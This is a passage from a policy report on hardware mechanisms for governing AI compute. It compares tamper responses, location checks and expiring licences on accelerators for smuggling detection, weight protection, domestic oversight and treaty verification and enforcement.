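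The objection applies more directly to expiring licences, because the issuer can stop a chip remotely by refusing to renew. One of the security goals of Petrie's off-switch is therefore to prevent anyone from misusing it to block legitimate work. A location check can raise the same problem. If chips lock themselves when they can't confirm that they are near an approved server, the server's owner can stop every chip in the area, though Aarne and Petrie note that the owner can't single out one device.

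Aarne and Petrie would share control of licences among several states. A chip would accept a licence from any one of them, so all of them would have to refuse before it stopped. Suppose there are five states, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing licences in a given year:

- If a chip needs licences from all five, the chance that it wrongly stops is 41%.
- If it needs three, the chance is about 0.9%.
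- If it needs only one, the chance is 0.001%.

The last rule protects owners best, but lets a single friendly state keep a violator's chips running. A majority rule is a compromise, though allied states might not decide independently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no prototype of a related idea, in which several parties must approve a training run. It lists open questions that would also affect shared licences, such as who chooses the parties and what happens when one doesn't reply.

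Another of Aarne and Petrie's proposals could make sabotage easier. Two blocs that don't trust each other could each supply a security processor, and the device might lock whenever the processors' outputs differed. Neither bloc could then secretly approve a forbidden workload, but either could stop the chip by making its processor give the wrong output, which is tolerable only if the lock is temporary.

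They would put enforcement mechanisms only on specialised AI chips, to protect ordinary users. They also suggest that chips could always allow work in small clusters, and perhaps always run certain approved models. This would address much of NVIDIA's concern about hospitals, as long as the tamper response didn't destroy the chip.

Reversible responses also reduce what a saboteur can gain. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic because it disrupts other work on the same system, and proposes adjustable speed limits instead. Even a full lock is much less costly than destruction if the owner can get it lifted. At $85 a day for each idle accelerator, an attacker would have to keep 10,000 of them locked for about 470 days to cause $400 million of damage. A rival state might still be satisfied with a much shorter delay at a critical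 point in a training race.

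## Which response suits which governance goal

The right response depends on who is likely to attack the chip, what they would gain from compromising one chip and from compromising thousands, whether they mind being caught, whether inspectors can reach the site, and whether the chip would be useful to them without its keys.

Stealing a model may take only one compromised chip, while escaping a limit on training takes thousands. Aarne and Petrie add that breaking rules on fine-tuning or deploying a model can take just a few. Petrie and Aarne's technical report sets out threat models for weight theft, domestic oversight, treaty verification and treaty enforcement, but not for smuggling. Their recommendations, like those in this section, are based on reasoning rather than trials.

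### Detecting smuggled chips

A reseller earns a markup on each smuggled chip, and thousands of these chips can give a buyer a cluster that export controls are meant to deny them. The two may react differently to detection. A reseller is often a registered company that inspectors can visit, and it wants to keep buying chips, so it has reason to avoid getting caught. The final buyer may be somewhere inspectors can't go. Aarne and Petrie think location checks could deter owners from reselling, but warn that the most malicious actors are the least likely to respond to sanctions.

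In a location check, a trusted server sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the signer is at most 1,500 kilometres away. But a smuggler who has copied the chip's attestation key can leave an ordinary computer near the server to answer while the chip goes abroad.

The chip should erase its attestation key when somebody breaks in, so that it stops replying and the verifier knows to investigate. Erasing the key goes further than the Chip Security Act's reporting rule. If every chip has its own key, hiding 1,000 chips by extracting their keys requires 1,000 successful extractions. Permanently disabling the chip would not improve detection, because erasing the key already stops the replies, and it would destroy chips that had only been handled roughly in transit.

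If the goal is to stop the buyer from using the chip, the chip needs a lock, such as a location check or an expiring licence. Under Petrie and Aarne's rule for guarantees about future use, an enclosure protecting that lock should permanently disable the chip after a breach. For a few hundred smuggled chips, erasing the boot key is probably enough unless a state backs the buyer.

### Protecting model weights from theft

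A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so they gain little by compromising thousands of chips. One chip may hold only part of a model. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, about ten times the memory of an H100. But the chip may also hold keys that decrypt the stored model files or the data sent by neighbouring chips, which could give the thief the rest.

Petrie and Aarne expect the attackers to be outsiders targeting the data centres that run finished models, or rogue employees at training facilities. An employee may fear being caught, but a foreign intelligence service may not care once it has copied the model's weights. A report can't bring the weights back in either case. Inspectors can usually reach the site because the owner wants the protection. The thief wants only the secrets that the chip's keys unlock and has no use for the chip itself.

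These answers suggest that the chip should immediately erase the session keys and the keys to weights and data, then report the tampering. Petrie and Aarne recommend deleting all keys and data, and warning others so that nobody reuses a compromised accelerator. The chip should erase the keys first, because that takes far less time than overwriting the data.

Disabling the chip would harm its owner, who is the victim, without stopping the thief. The owner should be willing to accept a sensitive alarm that only erases keys, since losing the weights would probably be far worse than an occasional interruption. However, an employee with legitimate access might copy the weights over the network without opening any hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could be set to send weights only to other approved devices, which would make this harder.

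### Overseeing domestic developers

A company that wants to evade a limit on training runs gains almost nothing from one unrestricted chip. It needs thousands, so it has to involve more people and risk more inspections. If the rule instead covers what people may do with a finished model, a few unrestricted chips could be enough to break it.

The company minds being caught because it has customers, executives and assets within reach of the courts. The law can also give inspectors access. However, a company that trains models only for its own use may not need its attestation keys, unless the regulator requires signed proof before it releases a model.

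Reporting and leaving the chip running therefore suits this goal best, provided that the penalty is large enough for the chance of detection. Petrie and Aarne also favour tamper evidence here, and they list four ways a company might cheat:

- exploiting a firmware flaw that it could later claim not to have known about;
- tampering with a few carefully chosen devices;
- exploiting ambiguities in how the rules classify workloads;
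- secretly changing the connections between clusters.

Only the second necessarily involves opening an enclosure, so a harsher tamper response would do little about the other three. The honest developer would still be harmed by its false alarms.

A stronger response may be justified when the possible harm is extreme. O'Gara and colleagues discuss reserving hardware monitoring for harms so great that no later penalty would be adequate, and relying on ordinary penalties for the rest. If a regulator is trying to prevent harm of that kind, waiting for an inspector may be too slow, and the chip could erase its boot key after a confirmed breach.

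A cloud company may own the accelerator while another company's model runs on it, so the regulator also needs to work out who tampered. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest requiring cloud companies to report violations on their hardware. The regulator could then suspect the customer if the cloud company reports promptly, and suspect the cloud company of involvement if it doesn't. If an enclosure is broken, though, the regulator would usually suspect the cloud company first, because its staff have access to the building.

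### Verifying a treaty

When governments use chips to verify a treaty, a state that cheats would probably do so in secret, since, as Petrie and Aarne point out, an open breach would leave nothing to verify. Compromising one chip gains the state little unless the treaty also covers small-scale uses. Baker and colleagues focus on workloads that use thousands of chips for several months, which gives inspectors many devices to examine and some time to examine them.

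Inspectors can visit a state as long as it pretends to comply. To keep pretending, the state needs working attestation keys so that its chips can send clean reports while they run the forbidden workload. Erasing a chip's attestation key would therefore expose the cheating, even though the chip could still compute.

Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence enough for verification. Baker and colleagues similarly require the chip's secure start-up mechanism to be at least tamper-evident, and treat stronger protection as helpful but optional. Tamper evidence is a reasonable start, but a state laboratory may be able to copy keys between inspections, so later enclosures should also erase the attestation key after a breach.

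Neither response helps if the state knows how to avoid the sensors. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state that helps design the enclosure might deliberately make it vulnerable to a particular laser attack. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing several enclosures inside one another, each designed and produced by a different bloc. A state would then have to get through at least one enclosure that its rivals designed.

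Another proposal is for chips to log when they are on and off, and for owners to explain the gaps. Suppose a state can copy keys from 50 chips at a time, and each batch takes three days. It could copy about 6,000 keys a year. If 1% of a 100,000-chip fleet is always off for repairs, the state could easily hide the 50 chips among those 1,000. Inspectors would have to compare the power logs with repair records and examine some of the supposedly faulty chips.

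### Enforcing a treaty after one side leaves

A state that openly leaves the treaty no longer minds being caught, can keep inspectors out, and doesn't need attestation keys. But it needs thousands of working chips, so the feasibility of an attack depends on the factors Petrie and Aarne identify: the success rate, the available equipment, and the time and cost per device. A state that takes a month to defeat the protections on one chip may still be unable to assemble a training cluster.

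Erasing the boot key slows the attack. Permanently disabling the chip does more, because the state can't save chips from failed attempts for later. The four answers therefore support Petrie and Aarne's recommendation to disable the accelerator before an attacker can bypass its rules, at least if the sensors catch most intrusions. The number of unrestricted chips the state has elsewhere also matters. Aarne and Petrie note that if only some data centres enforce the rules, a state willing to break them openly could move its work to other hardware.

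But Aarne and Petrie also give a reason to doubt that chips that enforce a treaty's limits make the treaty more stable. A state that has secretly learned to bypass the limits can pull ahead while the other state is still trying to remove them from its own chips. If the two had only agreed to verify each other's work, the other state could abandon the limits as soon as it detected a violation.

A simplified version of their model shows how much this lead matters. Let preserving the current balance of power be worth 1 to each side, winning an AI race be worth 1.5, and losing or suffering a catastrophe be worth nothing. If the first side to leave wins with probability *w*, and the race ends in catastrophe with probability *c*, staying is better when

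1.5 × *w* × (1 − *c*) < 1.

If leaving gives a state a 75% chance of winning, it should stay if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is above about 11%. This is close to the 10% in Aarne and Petrie's analysis. If the victim's locked chips raise the leaver's chance of winning to 90%, the chance of catastrophe has to exceed 26% for staying to be better. If an immediate response by the victim lowers the leaver's chance of winning to 60%, leaving is no better than staying, even with no risk of catastrophe.

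Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, as long as it addresses the risks that led to it. They make an exception if a state could do catastrophic damage or gain a decisive advantage before others could respond. With near-real-time verification, the state might have to do so within hours, which they don't currently find very plausible.

The two reports address different questions. Disablement makes it harder for a state to escape the limit after leaving, but it doesn't necessarily make the state less likely to leave. A treaty could reduce the problem by letting the remaining members jointly lift the limits on their own chips once one member has left. The departing state must not be able to veto that decision, and a single member must not be able to trigger it by falsely accusing another.

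### A government that expels inspectors and keeps 50,000 chips

Suppose a host government expels inspectors and keeps 50,000 accelerators, each as fast as an H100. Meta's Llama 3 training run took 864,000 chip-days on H100s. If all the chips worked together efficiently, the government could match that run in about 17 days.

Expelling people doesn't disturb the enclosures, so no tamper sensor fires. Whichever response the designers chose, the government still has 50,000 working chips after one day, and in that day it can complete about 6% of a run the size of Llama 3's. Baker and colleagues observe that expiring licences can still stop the chips. If all the chips received seven-day licences just before the expulsion, they could complete about 40% of the run before they stopped.

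The government has to open the enclosures to continue. Suppose its specialists spend 180 days learning to remove the licence check, then open 250 chips a day for the rest of the year, for a total of 46,250. Suppose also that the sensors detect 90% of the intrusions and that the government cannot replace an erased boot key.

| Design | After a day | Working chips after a year | Llama 3-sized runs in the year | Other chips left |
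|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report, no licence | 50,000 working chips | 50,000 | About 21 | None |
| Report, seven-day licence | 50,000 working chips | 46,250 | About 5.4 | 3,750 unopened |
| Erase the boot key, seven-day licence | 50,000 working chips | 4,625 | About 0.9 | 3,750 unopened and 41,625 undamaged but unable to start |
| Disable permanently, seven-day licence | 50,000 working chips | 4,625 | About 0.9 | 3,750 unopened |

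In this example, erasure and disablement limit the government equally well during the first year, but erasure leaves 41,625 chips undamaged. If the government obtained the firmware and a way to install it after that year, and could use those chips for two more years, the chips could provide enough computation for 35 more such runs. A 10% chance of this amounts to an expected 3.5 runs. Newer models may take far more computation than Llama 3, but the comparison between the designs would be the same.

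Almost half of the 0.9 runs comes from the first week, before anybody opens an enclosure. One-day licences would reduce that part from 0.4 runs to 0.06, but would leave honest owners more exposed to network failures. The table probably understates the difference between reporting and the stronger responses, because specialists can practise repeatedly on a chip that only reports tampering but may get only one attempt on a chip that disables itself.

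Permanent disablement is therefore the best response in this case, but the time it gains is useful only if other governments act. Baker and colleagues list options that include abandoning the limits too, sanctions, export controls, withdrawing security guarantees, and cyber or physical attacks. These would harm both sides, so ideally they would deter a violation and never be needed. If the violating government's chips only reported tampering and had no licences, it could match the Llama 3 training run before most sanctions had any effect.

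### Transit alarms with no sign of entry

Suppose 1,000 accelerators arrive at a licensed data centre and 12 of them recorded a tamper alarm on the way. Inspectors find no holes, broken seals or damaged mesh. If 1% of accelerators raise a false alarm in transit, as in the earlier example, about 10 false alarms would be expected, so 12 is not unusual.

An undamaged enclosure makes an attack less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose 0.9% of alarms are real, as in the fleet example, and inspectors would find signs of entry in 90% of real attacks. If they find nothing, the chance that the alarm was real falls to about 0.09%, or one in 1,100. Replacing the keys for $3,000 is then worthwhile if it would avert more than about $3.3 million of harm from a real attack. That could easily be true if the chip will handle the weights of a leading model, but perhaps not if it will run weather forecasts.

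Disabling the chips would have cost the owner $660,000 (12 × $55,000), almost certainly because of rough handling. Erasing their keys would have cost about $36,000, and reporting would have cost $6,000 for the inspections, plus the cost of any new keys the owner chose to install.

Baker and colleagues describe increasingly forceful ways to handle ambiguous evidence, which fit this case well:

1. **Ask for an explanation.** The carrier provides its shock and temperature records. If all 12 alarms occurred within the same minute, a hard bump is a likely cause.
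2. **Investigate more closely.** Inspectors check the 12 chips again, along with a random sample of those that raised no alarm.
3. **Use more intrusive checks.** With the owner's agreement, they examine parts of the hardware or records that would normally remain confidential.
4. **Pause the chips.** Keeping 12 accelerators idle costs about $1,000 a day, at the earlier estimate of $85 each. Pausing the whole shipment costs $85,000 a day, so it needs much stronger evidence.
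5. **Impose a partial penalty.** This is mainly for an owner who repeatedly has more unexplained alarms than others, and may be hiding one large violation among many small ones.

If the explanation is still uncertain after the second step, the owner could use the 12 chips for work that doesn't involve secret weights. This would limit the damage if an intruder had added a hidden circuit, which new keys wouldn't remove. Baker and colleagues note that arms-control researchers have found permanent consultative commissions useful for settling ambiguities. For a shipment between rival states, such a commission could agree on these steps before the first alarm.

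### When one device serves several goals

The same accelerator may have to protect a company's weights and help a regulator investigate that company. Protecting the weights calls for instant erasure, but an investigator would want to see what was in memory when the alarm went off. A dishonest developer could exploit instant erasure by setting off the sensors as inspectors arrive, destroying the evidence of a forbidden training run.

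An alarm on the day of an inspection would look suspicious. If a hall of 10,000 accelerators has ten false alarms a year, the chance of at least one that day is only about 2.7%. But that chance is still too high for the timing alone to prove misconduct, so a copy of the evidence should be kept outside the chip.

A chip could send a signed digest of its workload record to outside storage every hour. The digest wouldn't reveal the data, so inspectors would still need the developer's underlying records, but they could use the digest to detect later changes to the developer's copy. If the tamper alarm went off, at most an hour of work would lack a digest. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data a large model processes in everyday use would add only about 0.01% to the cost of processing it. They suggest encrypting the stored data and keeping it only briefly, because it gives thieves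 another target.

Erasing the attestation key quickly similarly conflicts with using it to sign a warning. Creating a signature might take a millisecond, about 10,000 times as long as IBM's module needs to erase its keys. *Provably safe systems* (2023), a paper on AI systems whose safety can be proved mathematically, proposes specifying precisely when a device warns its network and when it deletes sensitive information, but leaves the details open. A designer could have the chip sign a distress message in advance, then send it after erasing the keys. Somebody who stole the message could use it only to raise a false alarm.

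Erasing keys also conflicts with tracking smuggled chips, because a chip without an attestation key can't prove where it is. The chip could keep a separate key for location messages, which might help investigators find a workshop where smugglers open enclosures. But smugglers could copy that key too, so after an alarm, the verifier should treat the messages as leads, not proof of the chip's location.

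The hardest conflict is between verifying a treaty and enforcing it. A state may accept inspections but not a lock that its rivals control. Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which a few of the state's own chips approve its licences while the verifier monitors all communication with those chips, so it can see every licence but can't refuse one. This suits a state that fears sabotage, but a government that expelled the inspectors could keep issuing licences to all 50,000 chips.

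Permanent disablement also puts honest owners at risk. *Provably safe systems* argues that destructive components generally make physical attacks less rewarding, but warns that attackers could use them to shut systems down. All sites could therefore use the same hardware, with the destructive response active only at those covered by an enforcement treaty. Switching it on or off should require approval from several parties, so that neither the owner nor a rival controls it alone.

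### Matching responses to goals

| Goal | Likely attacker | Suitable response | Main condition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting smuggled chips | A reseller who minds being caught and a buyer who may not | Report location, and erase the attestation key after a breach | A register of owners and prompt inquiries when replies stop | The verifier may learn that a chip is missing but be unable to recover it or stop its use |
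| Protecting weights from theft | An outsider or rogue employee who needs only one copy | Immediately erase the session, weight and data keys, then report | Encrypted memory and the owner's own backups | Theft over the network may not trigger a sensor |
| Overseeing domestic developers | A company that fears penalties | Report and keep running | Unannounced inspections and sufficiently large penalties | The company can break rules without opening an enclosure |
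| Verifying a treaty | A state cheating in secret | Preserve evidence, and erase the attestation key after a breach | Access for inspectors and a jointly trusted way to issue new keys | A state that helped design the enclosure may know how to avoid the sensors |
| Enforcing a treaty after one side leaves | A state acting openly with thousands of chips | Erase all keys, then permanently disable the chip | Reliable sensors, short licences and few unrestricted chips elsewhere | False alarms destroy chips, and the limits may hold back the side that still complies |
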